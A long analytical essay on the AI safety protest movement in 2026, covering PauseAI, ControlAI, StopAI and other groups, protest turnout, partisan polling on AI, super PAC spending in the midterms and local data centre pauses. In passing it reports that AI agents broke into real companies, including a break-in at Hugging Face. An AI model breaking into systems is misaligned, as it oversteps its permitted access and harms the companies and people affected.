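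PauseAI says it has done all this on less than $600,000 since 2023, which is under $200,000 a year, or about $13,000 for each of 15 countries. The figure leaves out unpaid labour, including two years of full-time work by Fournes. Da Rui and Fournes expected the money to run out in October 2026. They wrote that $300,000 a year would let the organisation survive, while about $1 million would pay for more regional organisers and its first chapters in Asia. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. More money would pay for more trainers, but it's much less clear that the people they trained would stay involved.

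PauseAI's national chapters run their own activities but cannot contradict the federation's positions, including its call for a pause. The central organisation can withdraw a chapter's right to use the PauseAI name. Local groups refer press enquiries to national teams. Da Rui and Fournes want these controls because a fast-growing movement could drift towards general hostility to AI.

They have grounds for concern. In a comment on their post, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. Someone who joined because of copyright may not stay long in a group that won't let her campaign on it. The controls therefore protect PauseAI's message but leave its members somewhat less independent than Han's organisers left theirs.

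One of PauseAI's 2026 campaigns, "AI is not just coming for your job", tries to lead people from worrying about jobs to worrying about catastrophic risk. In France, supporters sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers, demonstrated in several cities on the same day and contributed over 70 personal testimonies. Nobody ran a version that started with extinction, so these numbers can't show whether starting with jobs helped.

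### Letters that take less than a minute

Supporters in France sent those emails with Activoice, a tool that lets a person send a personalised message to a representative in under a minute. Each national chapter chooses which politicians to target. PauseAI could not track participation before it introduced the tool. Its first campaign across the federation, timed for an AI summit in India, produced thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries and thousands of petition signatures.

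Da Rui and Fournes argue that the quality of the writing hardly matters. They say a politician who receives a mass of letters learns that many constituents made the effort to find out whom to write to and think about what to say. But Activoice does much of that work for the constituents. A politician who knows how the tool works should treat 1,000 messages as evidence that 1,000 people each spent a minute on the subject. That is still useful, but a campaign could learn more by phoning the senders and asking who would come to a meeting.

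ControlAI has collected many more messages, over 195,000 by its own count, but its work with British politicians is closer to that of Han's lone wolves. A team of three persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties to support AI safety measures publicly, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder new to the field. That would be about 7% of the roughly 1,400 members of the two Houses of Parliament. The count of parliamentarians is secondhand, and it measures public endorsements, which are easier for a politician to give than a vote against the party.

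If it is right, three people with good arguments achieved something that a march of 300 might not have. ControlAI's letters may have helped by showing parliamentarians that their constituents were interested, but we can't tell how much from the number of endorsements alone.

### Hunger strikes, pub meetings and blocked doors

Some campaigners want to put pressure on AI companies directly. Michael Trazzi, who had attended a small, brief PauseAI protest and found it frustrating, held a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025. He told Transformer that campaigners put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". A handful of other people fasted in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India. Hardly anyone will agree to do something so demanding, but hundreds of people joined marches that Trazzi later organised.

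Those marches were for Stop the AI Race, which wants each chief executive to promise to pause once all the others have agreed to do the same. This condition works like one of Granovetter's thresholds. An executive can make the promise without slowing down, which makes the demand easier to accept, but one company's promise achieves little. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, replied "I think so" in January when an interviewer raised the idea of a collective pause, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026).

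StopAI asks for much more. It wants the US government to shut down OpenAI and every other company building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a human can), and to ban the technology permanently. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's office, and earlier protests there led to arrests and criminal charges, according to Rote Fahne News' *San Francisco*. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

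Yet StopAI makes it easy for people to meet its members. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI (AI Protest Actions #1)* (2025) lists open meetings that the group held in the summer of 2025, every Wednesday in a San Francisco sports bar and every Sunday in a Berkeley pub. This may be a sensible way to recruit for risky protests. Da Rui and Fournes point out that among applicants to Freedom Summer, ties to other participants and experience of organising mattered more than strength of conviction in determining who went. Weekly meetings can create such ties, but judging whether StopAI's do would require attendance figures and the number of regulars who later risked arrest.

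Irreplaceable, which organised the national walkout of 20 October 2026, had existed for only about two months. Its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). They already knew how to organise and had members to call on, but a union does not necessarily support the group because one of its leaders helped to found it.

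### How many people have marched?

Estimates of the same crowd can differ without anyone being wrong. The London march in February 2026 had about 300 people at its peak, while Pull The Plug, which organised it with PauseAI, counted 500 over the whole day, including people who came to the discussion afterwards. For the San Francisco march on 11 July, Financial Express reported about 400 people and Rote Fahne News, a left-wing German site, about 350. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, reported "hundreds" from the scene.

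Later crowds in San Francisco were much smaller. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reported that dozens marched in September. About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI for the October walkout. In London, A News reported that hundreds joined PauseAI UK's march in November.

| Date | City | Main organiser | Size | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
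| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | A few dozen | Transformer |
| February 2026 | London | PauseAI and Pull The Plug | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the day | Transformer; Pull The Plug |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 | Trazzi, the organiser |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race and others | About 350 to 400 | Rote Fahne News; Financial Express |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Dozens | Africanews |
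| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco | Irreplaceable | About two dozen | KQED |
| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds | A News |

London's protests clearly grew between the summer of 2025 and February 2026. We can't tell whether they have grown since, because a turnout of "hundreds" could mean 200 or 900.

Turnout in San Francisco fell even though the public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face between the July and September marches, so the news evidently wasn't enough by itself to draw a large crowd. But the March and July marches were on Saturdays, while the September march was on a Thursday and the October rally on a Tuesday, when many people were at work. Stop the AI Race had also added to its single demand by September. It wanted the city to declare a local AI state of emergency, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs, and governments to agree on a treaty.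 The longer list might put off people like Robin Sloan who want one precise demand, though the day of the week is a simpler explanation.

The San Francisco crowd is also a poor guide to total turnout, since Irreplaceable organised rallies in 50 American cities and campuses. Two dozen people at each would make 1,200, but the true total could be much higher or lower. Adding up local counts would overstate it by counting some people twice. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reported that students at the Colorado School of Mines in Golden held their own walkout and then set off for the one in Denver.

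People at these rallies agreed more on a slogan than on what to ask for. The Denver organiser wanted a statewide moratorium and rules for data centres. In Boston, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association called for "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026).

One explanation for the small crowds is that campaigns long recruited people who were unlikely to protest. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said in 2024 that those who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". The February march in London drew different people. The protesters whom Transformer's reporter asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had not been following it, though it was dominating AI news that week. Many talked about water and data centres, and one, who makes children's picture books, had spent six hours on a flag that called AI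 "the thief of everything".

Da Rui and Fournes write that people who joined the march because of present harms came to support a pause "of their own accord" during the closing discussion. Transformer described a more varied crowd, including a musician who wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI. People who stay for a discussion that PauseAI helped arrange may also be more open to its ideas than those who go home.

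PauseAI UK organised the November march, and the three participants Yeni Şafak quoted all talked about extinction or loss of control, though the reporter may have picked them for that reason. The march suggests that a campaign with a fairly narrow message can bring out hundreds of people in a city the size of London, even though messages about extinction did badly in the message tests.

### Comparing signatures, letters and crowds

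Put side by side, the numbers mostly fall as the acts become harder.

| What people did | How many | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sent messages through ControlAI | More than 195,000 messages | ControlAI |
| Emailed representatives in PauseAI's India summit campaign | Thousands of emails | Da Rui and Fournes |
| Signed a petition in the same campaign | Thousands | Da Rui and Fournes |
| Marched in London in February 2026 | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
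| Applied to volunteer for PauseAI | About 200 a month | Da Rui and Fournes |
| Became paying members of PauseAI France | More than 100 | Da Rui and Fournes |
| Attended PauseCon in Brussels | About 80 | Da Rui and Fournes |
| Went on hunger strike in 2025 | A handful | Transformer |

All of these figures are self-reported, except those for the march and the hunger strikes. They also come from different groups and countries, so they don't show what share of letter-writers went on to march, whereas the Dutch peace researchers could show this for people who opposed the missiles. To calculate the share for letter-writers, PauseAI would have to follow the same people from their first email onwards. It was setting up a database for this in 2026.

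Signing a petition takes far less effort than marching, so comparing the numbers who do each can mislead. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the 300 people who marched in London with the more than 1,800 signatures on a petition that stopped a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town, and treats this as evidence that local harms move people and extinction does not. In the European surveys that Klandermans cited, about four times as many people had signed a petition as had joined a demonstration, so 300 marchers might correspond to about 1,200 signatures. The petition still drew much more support relative to population, since London has around nine million people, but the town's residents were also trying to stop one building near their homes.

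Many more people might sign an AI petition if a campaign reached them and asked. In Social Change Lab's British trial, more than a quarter of participants signed one. They had just been reading about AI's harms, though, so volunteers collecting signatures in person should expect a lower rate.

### Social Change Lab's advice to the movement

Social Change Lab called the distance between majority concern and low participation a "mobilization gap" in its funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Three of its researchers had already assessed the movement in *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025). They described it as small, concentrated in rich countries, and split between people who fight present harms and people who fear extinction. They thought most advocacy had been slow, led by experts, and cut off from wider public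 energy.

The report also estimates that civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding. This percentage shows how heavily campaigners are outspent, but not how much money they need. It also depends on the huge sums AI companies spend on computers, so it would fall if every campaign doubled its budget while total spending on AI tripled.

Rogers and colleagues advise the groups to coordinate, build shared infrastructure and direct money to decentralised public campaigning. Cathy Rogers told Transformer that the groups might find a common aim if they met regularly. The London march in February and the San Francisco march in July were steps towards this because each brought several organisations together, but it is harder for groups to agree on what they would accept from a government than to march together.

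In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), Social Change Lab also listed five things a movement needs: a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political opening. According to the article, AI had not yet had its triggering event, and people were still more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. Both judgements now look dated, because by 2026 more Americans were concerned than excited about AI, and AI agents had broken into real companies.

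According to the article, such events strengthen existing movements more than they create new ones, which is the main reason the list remains useful. If so, a group has to train its organisers before a disaster happens. PauseAI has built a system for responding quickly to news and first used it when Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos. Volunteers said the material helped them explain the news to people they knew, but the number of those people who came to a meeting would be a better test.

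The article is less convincing when it cites Greta Thunberg's solitary protest as evidence of how quickly a movement can grow. Her protest became famous because millions of students followed it. Nobody keeps a list of solitary protests that no one joined, so her success doesn't show how likely another protester is to have the same effect.

Disruptive protest can also change what other groups achieve. Rogers cites Insulate Britain, a climate group that blocked major roads. The public disliked its tactics, and the group declared that it had failed, but researchers at Social Change Lab credit it with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped moderate groups win changes in policy. By the same reasoning, StopAI could help PauseAI even if most people disapprove of StopAI. But other events at the time could have drawn attention to insulation, and blocking a road affects the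 public in a way that blocking OpenAI's door does not.

An experiment could test how onlookers respond to protests about AI. Researchers would randomly show people a news report about a peaceful march, one about activists blocking a company's entrance, or one with no protest. They would then ask what people think of a pause in AI development and offer them a place at PauseAI's next local meeting. They would need both measures because blocking an entrance could draw more attention to the demand while making people less willing to join anyone who supports it.

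## Can one campaign hold the left and the right together?

Most Democrats and most Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The shares were 77% and 53% in spring 2026, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), and 80% and 58% by summer. Campaigners need support from both parties to change federal law, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and the November elections left Democrats with at least 54 seats, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*. But the two parties' supporters worry about different harms, which makes them harder to unite.

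### Where the parties are close and where they are far apart

The table combines Annenberg's summer survey with two later polls. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The figures from The Pulse of NH come from the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
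|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will harm children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI will harm privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI will harm employment | 66% | 50% | 16 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 | The Pulse of NH |
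| AI will harm the environment | 58% | 37% | 21 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| AI brings a high risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 | The Pulse of NH |

Each of Annenberg's gaps has a margin of error of roughly 7 or 8 points, so the difference between a 9-point gap and a 15-point gap may be chance, but the difference between 9 and 30 is much less likely to be. A campaign that opens with children's safety starts with a majority in both parties, while one that opens with inequality starts with barely a third of Republicans.

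Keeping AI under human control also has wide support. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should treat it as extremely or very important, with similar shares in both parties. The parties also agreed about protecting workers. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats gave more to the environment. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to say that humans should stay in control. A Republican who also wants to beat China may stop prioritizing human control once somebody proposes slowing American companies down.

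Republicans are divided over Trump's handling of AI. In the October poll, 80% of those who identified with his MAGA movement approved of it, compared with 49% of other Republicans. Since MAGA supporters make up about six in ten Republicans, at most about a third of all Republicans disapproved. Yet 54% of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. At least a fifth of Republicans therefore want more regulation and don't disapprove of Trump's record on it. A campaign could win them over by asking for safety tests, but could lose them by arguing that the tests are needed because Trump has sold out to Silicon Valley.

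### Many voters trust neither party on AI

Political scientists say a party owns an issue when voters expect it to handle that issue better than its rival would. Neither American party clearly owned AI before the midterms.

| Poll in 2026 | Trust Democrats more | Trust Republicans more | Trust neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | Not reported |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | Not reported |
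| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 39% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | 26% | 19% | 49% |

The first two rows come from Fox News (2026) and Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). Those polls seem to have pressed voters to pick a party, and most did. When pollsters let people reject both parties, between 40% and 50% did, so much of each party's apparent support on AI was shallow. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) also found a small Democratic lead in early October, with many people unsure or trusting neither party.

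Annenberg measured this differently in the spring, by asking whether Kamala Harris would have handled each of eight policy areas better than Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans answered "about the same", compared with 7% and 6% on immigration. AI regulation was the least partisan of the eight areas, but the parties were still far apart on it, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying Harris would have done better.

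Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, thinks that because the parties have not taken fixed sides on AI, either could gain by finding a convincing approach. This is also a risk for a cross-party campaign, because a party that makes AI its own issue may drive away the other party's voters.

### Is opinion on AI sorting by party?

Partisan sorting can happen without any change in how many people hold a view. Suppose 60 of 100 Democrats and 60 of 100 Republicans want stricter rules. Two years later, 80 of the Democrats and 40 of the Republicans want them. The total is still 120 out of 200, so a campaigner who follows only the national figure would miss that Democrats are now twice as likely as Republicans to want stricter rules.

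Democrats seem to have become more negative about AI. In a Pew survey from June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). By October 2026, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said in an ABC poll that AI was bad for society. The questions differ, but the order of the parties has reversed. The parties' views of AI companies have also diverged. The Washington Times (2026) reported that these views were similar in 2024, but that two years later hardly any Democrats viewed the companies favourably, while Republicans had grown more positive.

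Data centres are often the main example in this debate. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* described a poll by Politico and Public First in which 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed building one within three miles of their home. The article added that hostility had grown faster among Democrats. Public First is a polling company that appears to have no connection with the super PAC network of the same name.

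Annenberg's panel, by contrast, gives no sign that the parties moved further apart between spring and summer. Opposition to a local data centre rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, narrowing the gap between them from 18 points to 15. The gap on regulation narrowed from 24 points to 22. Changes that small could be chance. Much of the sorting (the widening of the gap between the parties) may have happened earlier, between mid-2025 and Annenberg's first interviews in February 2026. A single poll can't show sorting because it measures the gap at only one time.

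The parties are more clearly divided in Congress, but mainly over data centres. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member's record on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Voters who take their opinions from politicians will therefore hear a party line on data centres well before they hear one on testing AI models.

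### How climate change became a party issue

A campaign on AI could lose its cross-party support if opinion divides by party, as it did on climate change. In his 1988 presidential campaign, George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect, and in 1992 he signed the United Nations climate convention. In Gallup's 1997 poll, about half of each party's supporters said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only around four in ten Republicans did.

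Much of the change began with politicians. Most people have no time to study emissions policy, so they rely on elite cues, the positions of leaders they already trust. Al Gore, the Democratic vice-president, became the best-known American advocate of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which required rich countries to cut emissions. Fossil-fuel companies and conservative think tanks campaigned against it, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Voters who knew nothing else about the treaty could now tell where their party stood. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed in 2003 how strong such cues can be. Students in his experiments judged a welfare policy mainly by which party he said supported it, but believed they had judged it on its merits.

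Candidates then had a reason to take sides on the issue. Democrats gained by promising climate laws to voters who increasingly expected them, and Republicans by opposing those laws as a burden on industry. A few Republicans did not follow their party. John McCain supported limiting emissions when he ran for president in 2008. Two years later Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who accepted the science, lost his primary by a wide margin, though he had also angered conservatives on other subjects.

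Finally, a view on climate became part of being a Democrat or a Republican. People who changed their view could find themselves disagreeing with their friends, and few could expect their own opinion to affect the climate. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap found in Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 that better-educated Democrats were more concerned about warming, while education had a weaker or even opposite effect among Republicans, so more information could not be counted on to bring the parties together.

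Democratic leaders, as well as Republican ones, may have contributed to partisan sorting on climate change. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that leading Democrats had dominated news coverage of the issue, and argued that many Republican voters became sceptical partly in reaction to them. If they are right, Bernie Sanders could make some conservatives less willing to support AI rules just by becoming the best-known advocate for them.

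Some of the same conditions already exist for AI. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and in December 2025 he ordered his administration to sue states that regulate it and to withhold money from them (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, 2026). Democratic-aligned groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, according to Newsweek.

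But Republican voters have not simply followed Trump. In Annenberg's panel, the share of Republicans who wanted more regulation did not fall in the months after his order. Republicans also used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, and some prominent Republicans still signal that this worry is acceptable. The industry's money is split too, since Anthropic has funded the campaign for stricter rules, while fossil-fuel companies offered nothing comparable.

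### One demand, two campaigns or a joint bill

Groups that want the same decision can cooperate without agreeing on their reasons. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, and more than a hundred spoke against a zoning exemption for a data centre. An organiser described Goths with nose rings alongside grandmothers with walkers, and said the fight was not political. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, which describes the meeting, suggests that Stop the AI Race took a similar approach by not specifying how its conditional pause would work. The group's March protest drew about 200 people, compared with around 25 at earlier American protests about AI safety.

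A campaign that leaves out the details of its demand postpones disagreement about them. In Howell, the commission could settle the matter by refusing the exemption. For a pause in AI development, someone would have to decide which models it covers, who inspects the computers and what happens if China refuses. A union leader and a nationalist who marched together for a pause might give opposite answers to these questions.

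Separate campaigns avoid some of this by letting each side speak to its own supporters, so Republicans don't have to take their view of AI from a socialist like Sanders. On the right, the writer Joe Allen promotes Humans First. The subtitle of his book *Dark Aeon* (2023), *Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, presents the technology as an attack on human nature, which should appeal to religious conservatives more than criticism of corporate power would. On the left, Sanders talks about jobs, democracy and privacy as well as human survival, and blames the billionaires who own the companies.

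The risk is that the two audiences end up wanting different things. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning new data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Someone who joins Humans First to protect human dignity may not see what data centres have to do with it. Separate campaigns would work best if their leaders privately agreed on a common demand, then explained it in their own words. The leaders would also have to accept that journalists will eventually ask each of them about the other campaign.

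When a Republican and a Democrat sponsor a bill together, voters in both parties can see one of their own politicians supporting it. The Republican senator Josh Hawley, who listed the loss of paid work first among AI's risks, joined the Democrat Mark Warner on a bill to track job losses from AI. Counting lost jobs is easy to agree on because neither senator has to accept the other's remedy. Warner's supporters might use the figures to argue for retraining, and Hawley's for limits on automation. But because the bill includes no remedy, it would do little by itself for someone who has lost her job or who fears people losing control of AI.

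These methods suit different stages, so a campaign could use all of them. It might recruit conservatives and progressives separately, bring them together for a single vote, and give legislators on both sides a bill they can sign on to. The evidence for combining the methods is indirect, but the climate case gives a good reason to try, because a Republican who joins because of another Republican has less to give up when Democrats adopt the cause.

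### Allies who do not want the same thing

Some disagreements are about whether a danger exists. Some opponents of the AI industry dismiss warnings of extinction as industry hype. Many residents who oppose data centres worry most about water, a concern that some AI safety advocates and Understanding AI consider greatly exaggerated. An advocate who says so at a residents' meeting may be right but still alienate the residents.

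Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI poses an existential risk, went to the London march in February 2026 and thought most of the speeches "were frankly dumb". He didn't mind having allies with other views, but felt he was supporting a general left-wing protest against big technology companies. A conservative would probably have felt this more strongly. The left and AI safety groups can disagree even when no Republicans are involved.

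These disagreements have carried into elections. In a North Carolina primary in March, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee. A super PAC led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported Foushee, who narrowly won. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who had written California's best-known AI safety bill, ran against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. A similar conflict crossed party lines in Alabama, where the League of Conservation Voters ran advertisements about data centres attacking Rhett Marques, a Republican whom the Public First network was supporting.

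Public anger about AI doesn't settle which remedy to choose. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at the webinar Mills covered that voters felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, and were not mad about any one thing to do with AI. Sanders and Allen can both speak to that feeling, but it is too general to write into a bill.

### Who paid for the AI campaigns of 2026

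The super PACs Public First and Leading the Future each backed both Democrats and Republicans, hoping to have allies whichever party won. Two newer super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mainly tried to defeat candidates they considered too close to the AI industry.

| Network | Where its money or leaders came from | What it wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light federal regulation that overrides state laws | 41 of the 48 candidates it backed for Congress won |
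| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei, and Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for AI companies, with support from both parties | 10 of the 17 candidates it backed for Congress won |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and two teachers' and professors' organisations | To make the industry's money a liability | All 5 of its general-election targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | To make Democrats the party that stands up to AI money | All 6 of its targets lost |

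The table draws on Gage and on NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The campaigns' exact spending is hard to establish. Public First put its own total at more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Gage, using federal filings up to 6 November, counted $72.3 million for all AI-focused super PACs. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own totals probably include races for state office and other costs that trackers of federal elections leave out.

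Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First's non-profit arm is awkward for a coalition. Amodei and his colleagues may sincerely want binding rules, as their spending suggests. But Anthropic sells AI, and voters who distrust AI companies have little reason to trust one of them to choose the rules. Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI money politically toxic, which is an odd aim for an ally of Public First. It also takes money from AI workers, although Brookings describes small donations from employees rather than millions from a company. The American Federation of Teachers backed Guardrails Alliance, so accepting AI companies' money for its training academy did not stop the union from opposing the industry in elections.

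Donors on the other side became uneasy too. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but withdrew the second gift after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not donate again.

### Why the Democratic wave spoils the test

Public First's Democratic candidates won, including Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado. Its Republican candidates mostly lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. These results don't show whether working with both parties is effective, because the same pattern would have appeared if no voter had cared about AI. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and voters in almost every demographic group moved towards them.

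Measuring how a candidate's position on AI affected her vote share would require comparing her with others of the same party in similar seats. Suppose Republicans in such seats did 10 points worse than in 2024, and those whom Public First backed did 7 points worse. Their stance on AI might have gained them 3 points, but a list of winners and losers wouldn't show this because most of them would still have lost.

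The same caution applies to the populist groups' record. Their 11 targets were 10 people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, and nine of the ten were Republicans. If each of those nine had an 80% chance of losing anyway, and the races were independent, there was a 13% chance that all nine would lose without the groups' involvement. A national wave raises that chance, because it tends to make a party's candidates lose together. The tenth target, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, is more interesting because he was a Democrat who lost in a Democratic year, but that is only one race.

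Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published had records that favoured the industry. This is weaker evidence than it sounds unless a much smaller share of the Republicans who survived in similar seats had such records.

In Florida's 25th district, Public First, which campaigns for AI regulation, backed the Republican, Scott Singer. His Democratic opponent, Jared Moskowitz, had received more than $300,000 of support from Leading the Future in the primaries, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Moskowitz won, so voters there either cared more about party than about AI regulation or didn't know which candidate Public First preferred.

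South Carolina's Senate race is the best evidence that AI as an issue affected results beyond the Democratic wave. Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024, and two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help Senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". But Democrats also won Senate races in Texas and Kansas, so Graham might have lost without the nickname.

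A national swing toward one party can't explain primary results, because the candidates belong to the same party. When CNBC counted, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, as had 10 of the 11 backed by Public First. The two networks have opposite aims, so voters are unlikely to have sided with both, and these records mostly reflect skill at picking likely winners. Picking likely winners also explains Leading the Future's 41 wins in November, many of them in safe seats.

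Public First lost one race, in Manhattan in June. It spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a vote for lighter rules. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attacks had raised Bores from single digits in the polls to within a few thousand votes of winning. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either AI company on children, jobs or the environment (Fortune, 2026).

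Public First has reason not to give up on Republicans, even if its defeats tempt it to. Some Republicans have differed with the industry in states where Democrats are weak. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate after months of public defiance over AI safety. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship, and he then backed state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

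## When the public becomes active, does policy follow?

Byron Donalds's support for AI rules in Florida will matter to campaigners only if it leads to a law. In 2026, American politicians sometimes called for regulation without passing any, and sometimes passed rules that pleased voters but did little about the danger those voters had in mind. But some towns and states did put real limits on data centres.

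### Business does best when voters aren't looking

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan decided whether one company could buy another against its managers' wishes. Many people can lose their jobs in such takeovers, but the public rarely takes an interest in the rules on them. Parties and legislatures mostly avoided the subject, so organised managers largely got the rules they wanted. Culpepper attributed the managers' success more to their lobbying skill and legislators' deference to their expertise than to their campaign donations.

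A rule on testing AI models is similar, because legislators depend on the companies to explain the technology. A legislator loses nothing by accepting a company's draft when no voter is paying attention, but she has to defend it once voters are. But attention removes only one of business's advantages, and companies can still win if the governing party is on their side.

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, also links attention to policy. They estimated support for 39 policies in each American state and found that state policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. How much attention an issue received was one of the largest influences on how often the two matched. Some of this link may run the other way, since newspapers cover a subject more when politicians are about to act on it.

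Da Rui and Fournes say that at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member, agreed with them but asked for more public support. A polite remark to campaigners is weak evidence of what she would do with that support. In Australia, a politician's staff told a volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. Where so few people write, one letter can be enough to get the offer of a meeting with an MP, as it was for a volunteer in Tasmania.

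The conference's most concrete result came from talking to politicians directly. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the Parliament, suggested extending the Act's code of practice towards restricting development above certain levels of capability. That suggestion is still far from a rule, but PauseAI got it without a mass movement behind it.

### What states and towns did about data centres

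American legislators have become much less eager to attract data centres. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) compared two sets of bills he had tracked, most of them in state legislatures. About 98 of the 308 bills in the 2025 set (32%) offered developers new or larger incentives, compared with about 54 of the 473 in the 2026 set (11%). Most bills never become law, so these figures measure what legislators chose to propose.

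*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction. Statewide pauses were rarer. Maine's legislature passed one in April, but the governor vetoed it, and New York's governor imposed the first in July. Local officials kept pursuing pauses after the midterms. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that six days after the vote, the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027 with no votes against. Some pauses have not lasted. Hill County, Texas, dropped its moratorium within weeks when developers sued.

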